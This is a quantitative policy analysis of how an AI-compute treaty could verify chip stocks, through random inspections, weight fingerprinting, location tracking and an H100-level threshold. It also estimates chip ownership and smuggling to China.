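If 10,000 chips are missing from a register of a million, about 300 checks are enough (own calculation). Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, uses the same formula and notes that it slightly overstates the number of checks needed, because it allows an inspector to pick the same chip twice.

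With 3N/d checks, inspectors find three missing chips on average, which leaves about a 5% chance of finding none. For other confidence levels, only the 3 changes, to 2.3 for 90% and 4.6 for 99%. A 50% chance of detection needs a multiplier of only 0.7, less than a quarter of the work needed for 95%, and might be enough to deter a government that has a lot to lose from exposure.

### Why faster chips do not mean fewer checks

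A treaty body cares about missing computing capacity more than missing chips. It therefore needs to choose a significant quantity, the amount of missing compute that inspections must be able to detect. (Nuclear inspectors use the same term for the amount of nuclear material they must not lose track of.) Call it Q, in H100-equivalents, and let C be the total capacity in the register. If each chip is s times as fast as an H100, the register contains C/s chips, and a loss of Q means that Q/s chips are missing. The rule becomes:

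n ≈ 3 × (C/s) / (Q/s) = 3C/Q

For a given stock and Q, both measured in H100-equivalents, the number of checks inspectors need does not depend on chip speed, because the proportion of chips missing stays the same. With a stock of 20 million and a Q of 10,000, they need about 6,000 checks whether they are looking for about 4,000 missing chips among 8 million B200s or about 32,000 among 63 million A100s (own calculations).

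Real registers mix fast and slow chips, so inspectors should make a chip's chance of selection proportional to its speed. Otherwise a violator would take the fastest chips, because it would need fewer of them. The estimated world stock in September 2026 is 42 million H100-equivalents in 31 million accelerators. With a Q of 10,000, inspectors would need 12,600 checks if they weighted selection by speed, and about 23,500 if every chip were equally likely to be selected and the missing ones were all B200s (own calculations).

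The treaty body can use the same selection rate everywhere, 3/Q for each H100-equivalent. It then has a 95% chance of discovering a loss of Q H100-equivalents, whether the loss comes from one country or from fifty.

If inspectors spread a round of checks over a year, however, a violator could take chips, train a model for 100 days and return them with a good chance of not being caught. To catch a 100-day absence with 95% probability, inspectors need to complete a full round every 100 days. The table applies this schedule to the 42 million H100-equivalents, with Q set to the capacity needed to complete a training run of each size in 100 days.

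| Run that the missing chips could complete in 100 days | Significant quantity (H100-equivalents) | Checks per round (own calculation) | Checks per year, at one round every 100 days (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | 11,700 | 10,800 | 39,000 |
| 10^25 operations | 1,170 | 108,000 | 393,000 |
| 10^24 operations | 117 | 1.08 million | 3.9 million |

The amount of inspection work therefore depends heavily on Q, and it also grows over time. The world's stock has been growing about 2.6-fold a year. If better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a dangerous model threefold a year (the figure Scher and colleagues cite), a treaty body that lowered Q to match would need nearly eight times as many checks each year as the year before (own calculation). Limiting chip production and algorithm research would slow both trends, but under a treaty that limited neither, the work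 would probably overwhelm inspectors within a few years.

### From checks to visits

Spreading the same chips across more sites increases the number of trips but not the number of checks. A site with a capacity of c H100-equivalents receives 3c/Q checks per round on average, and the chance that it receives at least one is 1 − e^(−3c/Q). Each row of the table divides 1 million H100-equivalents among sites of a different size. With a Q of 10,000, every row needs 300 checks.

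| Capacity of each site (H100-equivalents) | Number of sites | Average checks per site | Sites visited per round (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 3 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.3 | 260 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.03 | 296 |
| 0.05 (a home with one ordinary gaming card) | 20 million | almost 0 | 300 |

The same 300 checks can take anywhere from 10 to 300 trips, depending on how many sites they cover. Visiting only half of the large sites and checking twice as many chips at each would reduce travel but weaken the guarantee, because a violator who took all 10,000 chips from one building would escape detection whenever inspectors skipped that building.

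In the last row, inspectors would visit only 300 of the 20 million homes per round. Applied to all the world's gaming hardware (8 to 24 million H100-equivalents), the rule would require 2,400 to 7,200 checks per round, fewer than for accelerators (own calculation). Keeping a register would be a much bigger obstacle to covering gaming cards than the number of visits. The register would need entries for roughly 240 to 345 million desktop cards and laptop chips, whose owners sell them, give them away and throw them out without telling anyone. Inspectors would also need the legal power to enter private homes.

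### The CNAS registry proposal

The most detailed plan for random chip checks is in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The paper recommends that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, create a registry of exported AI chips. Owners would report whenever they resold, lost or destroyed a chip. Every two weeks BIS would select chips from the registry at random and tell their owners to present them at short notice.

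CNAS suggests that owners could mail the chips to one of 30 US commercial offices abroad instead of having an inspector visit. Staff there would compare each chip's identity with the registry, look for signs of tampering and check the shipping record to see where the package came from. They would return the chip within a day or two. The deadline for mailing a chip would be too short for an owner to bring it back from China or Russia unnoticed. If the chip did not arrive, BIS could investigate the owner, visit the site or temporarily bar the owner from receiving US exports.

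CNAS wanted 90% confidence that nobody had smuggled 10,000 or more chips in any six-month period. For a stock of 1 million exported chips, the formula gives 229 checks per half-year, or about 460 a year. CNAS rounds this to one chip in 2,000. That fraction stays the same as the stock grows because it depends only on how many smuggled chips BIS must be able to detect. For all of today's 31 million accelerators, the formula gives about 14,300 checks a year (own calculation).

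The estimated cost is low. CNAS assumes annual costs of $300,000 for each of 33 staff and about $0.9 million for equipment and replacement chips, plus $200 per check. That comes to $10.9 million for 500 checks a year and $11.8 million for 5,000. CNAS says the program could handle 30,000 checks for $10–12 million, but at $200 each, the total would be $16.8 million. The 14,300 checks above would cost about $13.7 million (own calculations).

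Mailing chips for inspection works well when they are on cards that slide out of a server. It is less practical for Nvidia's newer rack systems, which mount several chips on one liquid-cooled board, because the owner would have to remove and ship the whole board. An inspector would probably have to travel to check these systems.

Broken chips are a more serious difficulty. CNAS estimates that about 5% of A100s in heavy use fail each year. If that rate held for all 31 million accelerators, owners would replace about 1.5 million chips a year. A significant quantity, 10,000 H100-equivalents, is a tiny fraction of the stock. The sampling rule treats every absent chip as evidence of a violation. But if repairs and unreported sales left the registry out of date for 0.5% of chips, a round of 12,600 checks would find 63 chips missing for innocent reasons, and a real diversion of 10,000 would add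 only about three (own calculations).

The rule works only if owners can account for nearly every missing chip, for example by producing the broken one. Large data centers could do this because they already track their hardware, but households could not. For gaming cards, the register's error rate is probably a stronger reason to doubt that random checks could work than the number of homes is.

### Catching a prohibited run on declared chips

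A chip can also take part in a prohibited training run without leaving its declared location. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Shavit proposes a way for inspectors to detect this. During training, each chip's memory holds some of the model's weights. Built-in software would copy those weights at random moments, about once every ten days, and store a short digital fingerprint of each copy. The owner would keep records of every training run and show which run produced each fingerprint.

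Inspectors would pick chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, read the fingerprints and look for signs of tampering. A single fingerprint from a prohibited run would be enough to expose it. Shavit calculates the number of chips to check in each monitoring period as:

s = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H/aTC) × (1 − e^(−f·Tm))) × Tm/T

Here p is the desired chance of detection, H is the number of operations in the run, and T is the run's length in days. C is the number of chips in the stock, a is the number of operations each chip performs per day, and f is the number of fingerprints each chip saves per day. Tm is the length of the monitoring period in days.

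This is the earlier sampling rule with two additions. H/aT, the number of chips the run needs, replaces d, the number of missing chips. The term with e is the chance that a chip saved at least one fingerprint during the monitoring period, which is about 95% for 30 days. The final Tm/T spreads the work over the whole run, since a long run gives inspectors several chances to catch it.

Shavit's examples assume a 90% chance of detection, 30-day monitoring periods and a stock of H100s that each perform 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. The table below gives figures for runs lasting a year, and its last column scales them up to today's stock.

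| Training run | Operations | H100s needed for one year | Checks per year, 10 million H100s | Checks per year, 42 million H100-equivalents (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 10 | 2.4 million | 10 million |
| PaLM | 2.6 × 10^24 | 82 | 299,000 | 1.3 million |
| Projected 280-billion-parameter model | 9.9 × 10^24 | 314 | 77,200 | 324,000 |
| Projected 1-trillion-parameter model | 1.3 × 10^26 | 4,030 | 6,020 | 25,000 |
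| Projected 10-trillion-parameter model | 1.3 × 10^28 | 412,000 | 58 | 240 |

Larger training runs are easier to catch because they leave evidence on more chips. To catch a run the size of the one that trained GPT-3, a 2020 model, inspectors would have to check about a quarter of the world's chips every year. For a run of around 10^26 operations, they would have to check about one chip in 1,700.

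Some assumptions make the estimates cautious. Shavit assumes, for example, that a violator runs every chip at full speed, although real training runs achieve much less and so need more chips. A longer training run needs fewer chips, but each can be selected for inspection more times, and Shavit finds that the violator's chance of escaping detection rises by less than 5%.

Other assumptions favor the inspectors. The stated chance of detection applies only to runs of at least twice the limit H. Fingerprints from the first H operations look the same as those from a permitted run that stopped in time, so in a run of 2H, only the second half leaves incriminating fingerprints. Several owners could also each contribute a few chips to a shared run. Shavit proposes sampling the whole world's stock as if it had one owner, so the larger stocks in the table matter for a treaty.

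The largest gap in the scheme is that chips are also used for work other than training. Shavit knows of no straightforward way to tell training apart from, say, climate modeling, and expects that some chips would have to be exempt from fingerprinting until someone finds a way. The exempt chips would need some other form of monitoring, because otherwise a violator would train on them.

### Chips that never entered the register

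Inspectors who sample chips from the register cannot find undeclared ones, however large the sample. A country could declare 1 million accelerators, keep another 100,000 undeclared in a warehouse, and pass every such check.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear sites, originally concentrated on the sites that countries declared. Baker found no case in which a country diverted a significant quantity of material from a site under this system, known as comprehensive safeguards, but the system repeatedly failed to find secret sites. The IAEA began investigating undeclared facilities in Syria, North Korea and Iran mainly because national intelligence agencies had tipped it off. It also investigated undeclared facilities in Iraq, where it had exceptional powers after the Gulf War.

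Outside estimates of how many chips exist are too rough to show whether the register is complete. Chip designers' sales records would be a much better check, because they can contain serial numbers. For future chips, Baker suggests monitoring equipment at the factories, so that a chip enters the register when it is made.

Inspectors at a declared site can also look for extra chips. Baker proposes that they count the chips in server rooms, check rooms that supposedly contain none, and watch the exits in case someone moves hardware during the visit. These searches take longer than confirming a few serial numbers, and they work only at addresses the treaty body already has. To find chips in other buildings, the treaty body needs tips, procurement records, or signs such as heat and power use.

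### Remote location tracking

Inspectors would need to visit fewer chips if chips could report their own locations. One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a signal. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be no more than 1,000 kilometers away (own calculation). The chip's owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it arrive sooner. This method can often show that a chip is in the right part of the world, but not that it is in a particular building.

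Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software already estimates where chips are from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. It covers over 100,000 data-center GPUs, or about 0.3% of the world's accelerators (own calculation). Nvidia will also continue to check chips in person at customers' sites after delivery.

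The US Congress may soon require some form of tracking for advanced AI chips shipped abroad through the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed including the act and related bills in the annual defense bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congress had not passed the bill by December 4.

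Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, examines the version of the act that a House committee passed in March 2026. It would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for exported chips. The department could choose among several, including location signals and "periodic on-site audits", so the act would not necessarily lead to remote tracking. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that the text does not require inspections to be random or at short notice, so owners could prepare for them. The objection is sound, because the sampling rule assumes that an owner cannot predict which chips inspectors will ask for and put them back before the inspection. Baker notes that under the IAEA's stronger agreements, inspectors may arrive with two hours' notice.

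Chip companies have given conflicting accounts of whether tracking is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's use of Fleet Intelligence supports Foster's account, at least for customers who cooperate.

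A treaty would have to deal with owners who don't cooperate, including governments. Shavit points out that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its security features, which is one reason the fingerprinting scheme still includes physical inspections. A chip in storage also sends no signals. The Chip Security Act is also too narrow for a treaty, since it covers only exports and would leave chips inside the United States untracked.

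Remote tracking would still save work by helping inspectors decide where to go. They could follow up on chips that stopped responding and visit a random sample of the rest to check their reports. If 1% of the world's accelerators were not responding at any time, that would be about 310,000 chips (own calculation), so inspectors would have to follow up mostly by asking owners for explanations.

### What declarations, tracking and visits cost

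**Declarations.** The work of declaring chips depends more on the number of owners than on the number of chips. A cloud company can export a list of a million serial numbers from its inventory software. If each of the 240 to 345 million gaming cards and laptop chips took its owner ten minutes to declare, the total would be 40 to 58 million hours, or a year's work for roughly 24,000 to 34,000 people (own estimate).

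Once a chip supports remote tracking, each additional report costs almost nothing. Nvidia's software is free to customers (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The main costs are designing secure chips and following up on those that stop reporting. Older chips that lack the necessary features would still need visits.

**Visits.** At CNAS's figure of $300,000 a year per staff member, an inspector costs about $1,400 per working day. CNAS expects a check to take less than ten minutes, so 30 checks at a large data center take about five hours. Including a day for travel, the staff cost is roughly $90 per check. If an inspector visited two homes a day, checking each gaming card would cost nearly $700. Even so, the 2,400 to 7,200 home checks in a round would cost only $1.6 to $5 million (own estimates), far less than the value of owners' time spent on declarations.

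Checks also interrupt the owners' work. For a deliberately pessimistic estimate, Baker assumes that each check takes 100 chips out of use for a day and that AI chips generate all of the world's economic output. Under these assumptions, checks aimed at detecting 10,000 missing chips would cost 0.006% of world output, about three times Baker's estimate for nuclear inspections. The actual share would be much smaller because AI chips produce only a fraction of world output.

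### How the work compares with existing inspectorates

The IAEA is the closest model for a treaty body. It reports carrying out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 nuclear sites and other locations in 2024. In 2023, when the number of activities was similar, its inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field, according to NEI Magazine. That works out to an average of nearly five days per activity, but a full inventory at a large nuclear plant can take up to ten inspectors one to two weeks, according to an IAEA publication cited by Baker.

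Shavit reports 280 active IAEA inspectors in 2021. It assumes that a chip inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, especially if owners brought them to a central location. CNAS assumes the same workload for each of its offices. At ten minutes per chip, 1,000 checks would take about 21 working days. IAEA inspectors average about 50 days a year in the field (own calculations), so the assumption seems reasonable where many chips are in one place.

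| Task, for 42 million H100-equivalents | Checks per year | Inspectors needed | Share of the IAEA's 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find missing chips able to complete a run of 10^26 operations | 39,000 | 39 | 14% |
| Find missing chips able to complete a run of 10^25 operations | 393,000 | 393 | 140% |
| Find missing chips able to complete a run of 10^24 operations | 3.9 million | 3,900 | 1,400% |
| Catch a year-long run of about 10^25 operations on declared chips, using fingerprints | 324,000 | 324 | 116% |

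(All figures are own calculations. The first three rows assume a 95% chance of detection and a round every 100 days. The last assumes 90%, as Shavit does.)

In 2023 Shavit estimated that catching a training run of about 10^25 operations anywhere in the world would take 232 inspectors, "given several more years of hardware progress". The world's stock of chips is already about 40% larger than in that scenario, so the table gives 324 inspectors.

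Before the COVID-19 pandemic, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has about 500 staff in total, inspected 241 industrial sites a year out of roughly 5,000 open to inspection. Most sites therefore went years without a visit. A treaty body that covered thousands of small computing sites might have to accept similar gaps.

BIS has less capacity for this kind of work. CNAS reports that BIS made about 1,000 end-use checks in 2021, covering all the goods it regulates, of which AI chips are a small part. About nine-tenths took place after shipment, to confirm that the goods had arrived and buyers were using them as promised. One visit could cover many chips at a large site, so this number is not directly comparable to the 14,300 annual checks that the CNAS formula gives for all accelerators. But BIS could not take on that work within its existing program. CNAS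 asked Congress for about $57 million a year in additional funding, most of it to modernize the bureau's other enforcement work.

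## A line at the performance of one H100

A per-chip threshold of 15,824 TPP, the rating of one H100, would cover about 17 million of the world's 31 million accelerators. Those chips account for about 35 million of the 42 million H100-equivalents sold by September 2026 (own estimates). No gaming card reaches this threshold. The threshold's main weakness is that it would miss about 90% of the computing capacity that companies in China have acquired through official channels.

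### Chips above the line

The table sorts the inventory's accelerators by TPP. As before, the figures for named models run to late 2025, and one row covers everything sold since.

| Accelerators at or above 15,824 TPP | Chips (millions) | H100-equivalents (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100, H200, H800 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Nvidia B200, B300 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| AMD MI300X, MI325X, MI350X, MI355X | 0.6 | 0.9 |
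| Google TPU v7 | 0.08 | 0.2 |
| Sold from late 2025 to September 2026 | about 9 | about 23.5 |
| **Total (own estimate)** | **about 17 (14–20)** | **about 35 (28–43)** |

The row for recent sales is the least certain. The inventory assumes that the average accelerator sold in 2026 equals 2.2 H100s, while a Blackwell chip equals about 2.5. Roughly 2 million slower chips among the 11 million sold would explain the difference. Few of these slower chips are likely to be recent TPUs. Epoch AI counts 800,000 TPUs in Broadcom's third fiscal quarter, and they average 2.5 H100s each, so hardly any can be the slower v6e (own calculations).

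"One H100" is also an inexact threshold, because versions of the chip differ in speed. The TPP of 15,824 is for the version that Nvidia mounts on server boards. Nvidia also sells slower plug-in H100 cards, with a TPP of about 12,100 or 13,400 depending on the model, and the plug-in H200 is no faster than the faster H100 card (own calculations from Nvidia's specifications). All of these cards fall below the line. Epoch AI's sales figures don't separate the versions, so the table counts every H100 and H200 as covered. If a tenth were plug-in cards, the true count would be about 0.4 million lower. To cover every H100, a treaty would have to name the chip or set the threshold near 12,000.

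The fastest workstation card, the RTX PRO 6000, has a TPP of 8,000, about half the threshold, and the RTX 5090 has 6,704. These figures include only dense operations. If TPP were calculated from Nvidia's advertised 4-bit speed, which is doubled to account for skipped zeros, the RTX PRO 6000 would have a TPP of 16,000, just over the line (own calculation). A definition that allowed this doubling could add several hundred thousand workstation cards to the register.

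Offices can still contain covered chips. Nvidia's DGX Station, a deskside computer, uses the same class of Blackwell chip as a data-center server, so its owner would have to declare it.

### Chips below the line

| Accelerators below 15,824 TPP | Chips (millions) | H100-equivalents (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Google TPU v4 to v6e | 5.6 | 2.9 |
| Amazon Trainium1, Trainium2, Inferentia | 1.6–2.4 | 1.0–1.1 |
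| Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C, Cambricon Siyuan 590 | 1.4 | 0.75 |
| Nvidia A100, A800 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| AMD MI300A, MI250X | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Nvidia V100 | up to 0.7 | under 0.05 |
| Sold from late 2025 to September 2026 | about 2 | about 1.5 |
| **Total (own estimate)** | **14–15** | **about 7** |

Google's TPU v6e accounts for much of this. It has a TPP of about 14,700, 7% below the threshold, and its 2.3 million units amount to 2.1 million H100-equivalents. By early November 2025, 94% of the TPU capacity Google had received was below the line (own calculation). AMD's MI300A, which national laboratories use for scientific computing, falls short by less than 1%. Neither company was trying to avoid a treaty, but a designer who was could sell a chip rated at 15,800 and lose almost no performance.

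Whether Amazon's Trainium3 falls above the line depends on the number format. Based on Amazon's specifications, its TPP is about 20,100 in 8-bit arithmetic but 10,700 in 16-bit (own calculations). US export rules avoid this ambiguity by using a chip's highest result across formats, and a treaty could do the same.

This line would have covered about 68% of accelerator capacity in late 2025 and would cover about 83% now (own calculations). The share has risen because Nvidia, Google and AMD now sell mostly faster models. All the Chinese chips in the inventory still fall below the line. The fastest, Huawei's 910C, has a TPP of 12,500 to 12,800.

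Enough slower chips can do the same work as H100s. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, runs on Ascend chips. Cottier's report on the site, summarized in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, puts its capacity at 7% of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center. Epoch AI earlier put the largest known site at about 700,000 H100-equivalents. If Colossus 2 is at least that big, Horinger has at least 49,000 H100-equivalents, enough for four training runs of 10^26 operations in 100 days (own calculation). Under a one-H100 line, China would not have to declare any of its Ascend chips.

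### Who owns the covered chips

Koopmanschap and Barten use ownership data to ask how much hardware a country could hide. They write that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million "chips" to the companies that own them. They divide the other 4.5 million into 1.12 million in China and 3.36 million with other owners.

These figures are in H100-equivalents, not chips. The company figures show this, but the total alone doesn't, because the number of accelerators sold by the end of 2025 also happened to be a little over 20 million. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's capacity at the end of 2025, or 14.3 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI puts the cloud company CoreWeave at about 852,000 and xAI at about 550,000, which brings the total for the seven companies to 15.7 million (own calculation).

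Chinese companies had officially bought about 3 million accelerators, mostly H20s and Ascends, which add up to about 1.1 million H100-equivalents (own calculation). This confirms that the 1.12 million figure for China is in H100-equivalents. Anyone who read it as a count of chips would underestimate the number of entries China would have in a full register by almost two-thirds.

The next table updates the figures by applying each owner's 2025 share to the September 2026 total.

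| Owner | End of 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | September 2026, at unchanged shares (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | 14.3 | 29.8 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 1.8 |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 0.55 | 1.1 |
| Chinese companies, official purchases | 1.12 | 2.3 |
| All others | 3.36 | 7.0 |
| **Total** | **20.2** | **42** |

The shares have probably changed since then. In the quarter to January 2026, the five largest buyers' share of Nvidia's data-center revenue fell to just over 50%, and Nvidia attributed most of its growth to other customers. Anthropic, which used to rent nearly all its chips, is now buying its own. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that a one-gigawatt deployment is under way. Epoch AI converts a gigawatt to roughly 600,000 TPU v7s, or about 1.4 million H100-equivalents (own calculation).

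China's 2.3 million looks too high. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026. That would be under 0.6 million H100-equivalents in the first nine months if Nvidia kept its late-2025 share of sales (own calculation). China would have to make up the rest with large licensed purchases from Nvidia, but by the end of January Nvidia had shipped none of the H200s that the US government had approved for China.

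Epoch AI's ownership shares are estimates. For the five large companies, Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's statements about its biggest customers, uses analysts' figures to divide Nvidia's revenue from those customers among them, and checks the result against each company's capital spending. It then adds 3–6% to their chip counts because large buyers pay less per chip. CoreWeave's figure is more certain because the company publishes its power capacity and has disclosed how many GPUs it runs.

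All these shares include chips below the line. Among covered chips, the five companies' share at the end of 2025 was about two-thirds, or about three-quarters with CoreWeave and xAI included (own estimates). The five companies' share is slightly lower than their share of all accelerators because the line excludes Google's and Amazon's older chips. Google held the most capacity overall, as Epoch AI found, but Microsoft, the largest buyer of Nvidia's chips, would probably have had the most to declare.

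China's official share falls much further, from 5.5% of all capacity to about 1% of covered capacity. The only covered chips that Chinese companies had officially acquired in quantity were about 116,000 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. The other 1.0 million H100-equivalents were below the line (own calculations). In a treaty between the two countries, the United States would declare nearly all of its capacity and China very little. American negotiators would probably not accept that, whatever the global coverage rate.

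### Declarations, sites and checks

Most declarations would come from small owners, although the largest owners would declare most of the capacity. Epoch AI knows of at least dozens of neoclouds, and CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is bigger than the next 15 in the United States and Europe combined. Other owners include universities, banks, hospitals and companies with a server or two. If unnamed owners hold about 3.5 million covered chips, and a tenth of those are in small holdings averaging 16 to 64 chips, there would be roughly 5,000 to 22,000 small declarants (own estimate). Nobody has counted them, so this is little more than an order-of-magnitude estimate.

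Ownership can be complicated even at the largest data centers. xAI owns Colossus 2 jointly with outside investors. At the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, Crusoe and Blue Owl own or co-own the site, Oracle is reportedly buying all the computing hardware, and OpenAI uses it. A treaty would have to specify which party declares the chips, or they could be registered twice or not at all.

A register of owners would also do little to identify who is training models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic about 1.2 million, nearly all of them rented. Neither developer would have had much to declare, so the treaty body would also need customer records from the cloud companies.

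Public sources trace far more chips to an owner than to an address. Koopmanschap and Barten report that 78% of the world total has a named owner, but Epoch AI's catalog of large data centers accounts for only 15%. Declarations would have to supply the remaining addresses. If the covered chips sit in 300 to 1,000 large data centers plus one site for each small owner, the register would list between 5,000 and 23,000 sites (own estimate).

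Under the sampling rule, inspectors would need about 9,000 checks per 100-day round, or 33,000 a year (own calculation, with a range of 26,000 to 40,000), to find a loss large enough for a run of 10^26 operations. This would take about 33 inspectors. Almost all the checks would be at large sites, which inspectors would visit nearly every round. Small owners would account for about 200 checks a round, each usually requiring a separate trip. In total, inspectors would make 500 to 1,200 visits a round, or roughly 1,800 to 4,400 a year (own estimate), comparable to the IAEA's 3,000 verification activities.

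Covering every accelerator would take 39,000 checks a year. The one-H100 line removes almost half the chips from the register, which mainly reduces record-keeping. It cuts the number of checks by only about a sixth, because the removed chips are slow.

### Why an unknown owner is not a hidden one

Koopmanschap and Barten put 3.36 million H100-equivalents in an "other" group. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes this group to the lack of a full breakdown of the smaller owners, so the figure isn't evidence of a large secret stock. Nvidia, its distributors or the server makers usually know who these customers are, even though the public doesn't.

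Some of the group can be identified. "Sovereign AI", Nvidia's label for projects that other countries' governments promote, made up 15% of its data-center revenue in 2025. Governments tend to announce such projects publicly. If these customers received the same share of the chips, they hold about 1.3 million H100-equivalents (own estimate). Tesla has disclosed another 120,000, and AMD's MI300As, which Epoch AI also places in this group, add about 110,000. If smuggled chips account for about 660,000 and none of these categories overlap, about 1.2 million remain for neoclouds, universities and ordinary companies (own calculation).

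Koopmanschap and Barten likewise expect that investigators could trace much of the group, leaving "on the order of a million chips" unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. It should be read as a million H100-equivalents, or about 400,000 Blackwell chips. By their conversion, a cluster of that size would draw about a gigawatt of power (own calculations), as much as the largest known data centers. One owner could hardly conceal all of it in one place, but many owners could each hold a small part without hiding anything.

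Chips can also be hard to locate because they are not yet running. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were in operation, assuming a lag of one quarter between sale and use. The remaining 4 million exceed the "other" group. An inspector who compared sales with working data centers would count them as missing, though most were presumably awaiting installation. Nvidia also held $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025, which the ownership figures leave out. The treaty would need to require manufacturers and distributors to declare their chips too.

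### How many covered chips reached China illegally

Among the owners of untraced chips, those with smuggled chips have the clearest reason to stay silent. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached mainland China in violation of US export controls by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate corresponds to 466,000 physical chips. Epoch AI combined two methods, one based on chips that went missing outside China and the other on the market inside it.

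The first method starts with indictments and news investigations, whose allegations add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up nearly 90% of that capacity. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, and Bloomberg reported that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had about 50,000 fewer Nvidia chips in its data centers than it had imported. Epoch AI reduces the total for allegations that may be false or overstated, then scales it up for undetected cases. The result is about 530,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

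That result depends mainly on the detection rate. Epoch AI assumes that 25% of smuggling has been detected but considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. It bases the 25% figure partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be poor guides to chip smuggling.

The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. Journalists found dozens of sellers, and Epoch AI's range for 2024 is 38 to 150. Annual sales per seller are much less certain, with a usual range of 204 to 12,000 chips. With buyers who arrange their own imports included, this method gives about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The two methods' results agree well, but the intervals are so wide that this agreement is only weak evidence for either estimate.

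Customs data provide a partial check on the smuggling estimate. Epoch AI finds that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the ratio of value to computing capacity in the Supermicro case, the gap of about $3 billion would represent about 170,000 H100-equivalents (own calculation). Epoch AI also estimates from customs and production data that about 10% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 ended up in China. Official purchases and the central smuggling estimate add up to about 9% of the 2025 total (own calculation), so a smuggling estimate of several hundred thousand H100-equivalents seems reasonable.

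Chinese universities and research institutions were still acquiring restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026, according to C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks. It identified at least 56, worth $1.7 million. In trade records from 2023 to 2025, it also found 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million. At the same ratio, those shipments held roughly 750 H100-equivalents, about a thousandth of Epoch AI's central estimate (own calculation). C4ADS counted only chips that documents named explicitly, and says its findings almost certainly understate the total.

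C4ADS also values Megaspeed's reported Nvidia imports from 2022 to 2025 at $4.6 billion. That figure covers all the hardware, not just the 50,000 chips in dispute, and Nvidia later located most of it in Megaspeed's data centers. Nobody has publicly established where the disputed chips went.

Almost all the smuggled capacity is above the one-H100 line, because by Epoch AI's estimate the chips are mostly H100s, H200s and Blackwells. About five-sixths of the capacity covered in China at the end of 2025 would have been smuggled (own calculation). Selling these chips is not illegal within China, according to Epoch AI, but owners would still hesitate to declare them to an international body if they expected to lose them or expose their suppliers. A promise not to punish owners who declared by a deadline would probably add more of these chips to the register than inspections could.

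### What the uncovered chips could train

The table converts the main amounts into training runs. The rows overlap and should not be added together.

| Stock | H100-equivalents | Runs of 10^26 operations in 100 days (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|
| All accelerators below the line, September 2026 | 7 million | 600 |
| Chinese companies' official stock below the line, end of 2025 | 1.0 million | 85 |
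| Smuggled to China, end of 2025 | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) | 56 (25–137) |
| No publicly named owner, September 2026, at 2025 shares | 7 million | 600 |

The threshold excludes the first two rows by design. Gaming and workstation cards nominally add another 8 to 25 million H100-equivalents to the uncovered total. Covering the older accelerators and the cards would require a much lower threshold. Most of the compute in the last row would become covered as soon as its owners filed declarations.

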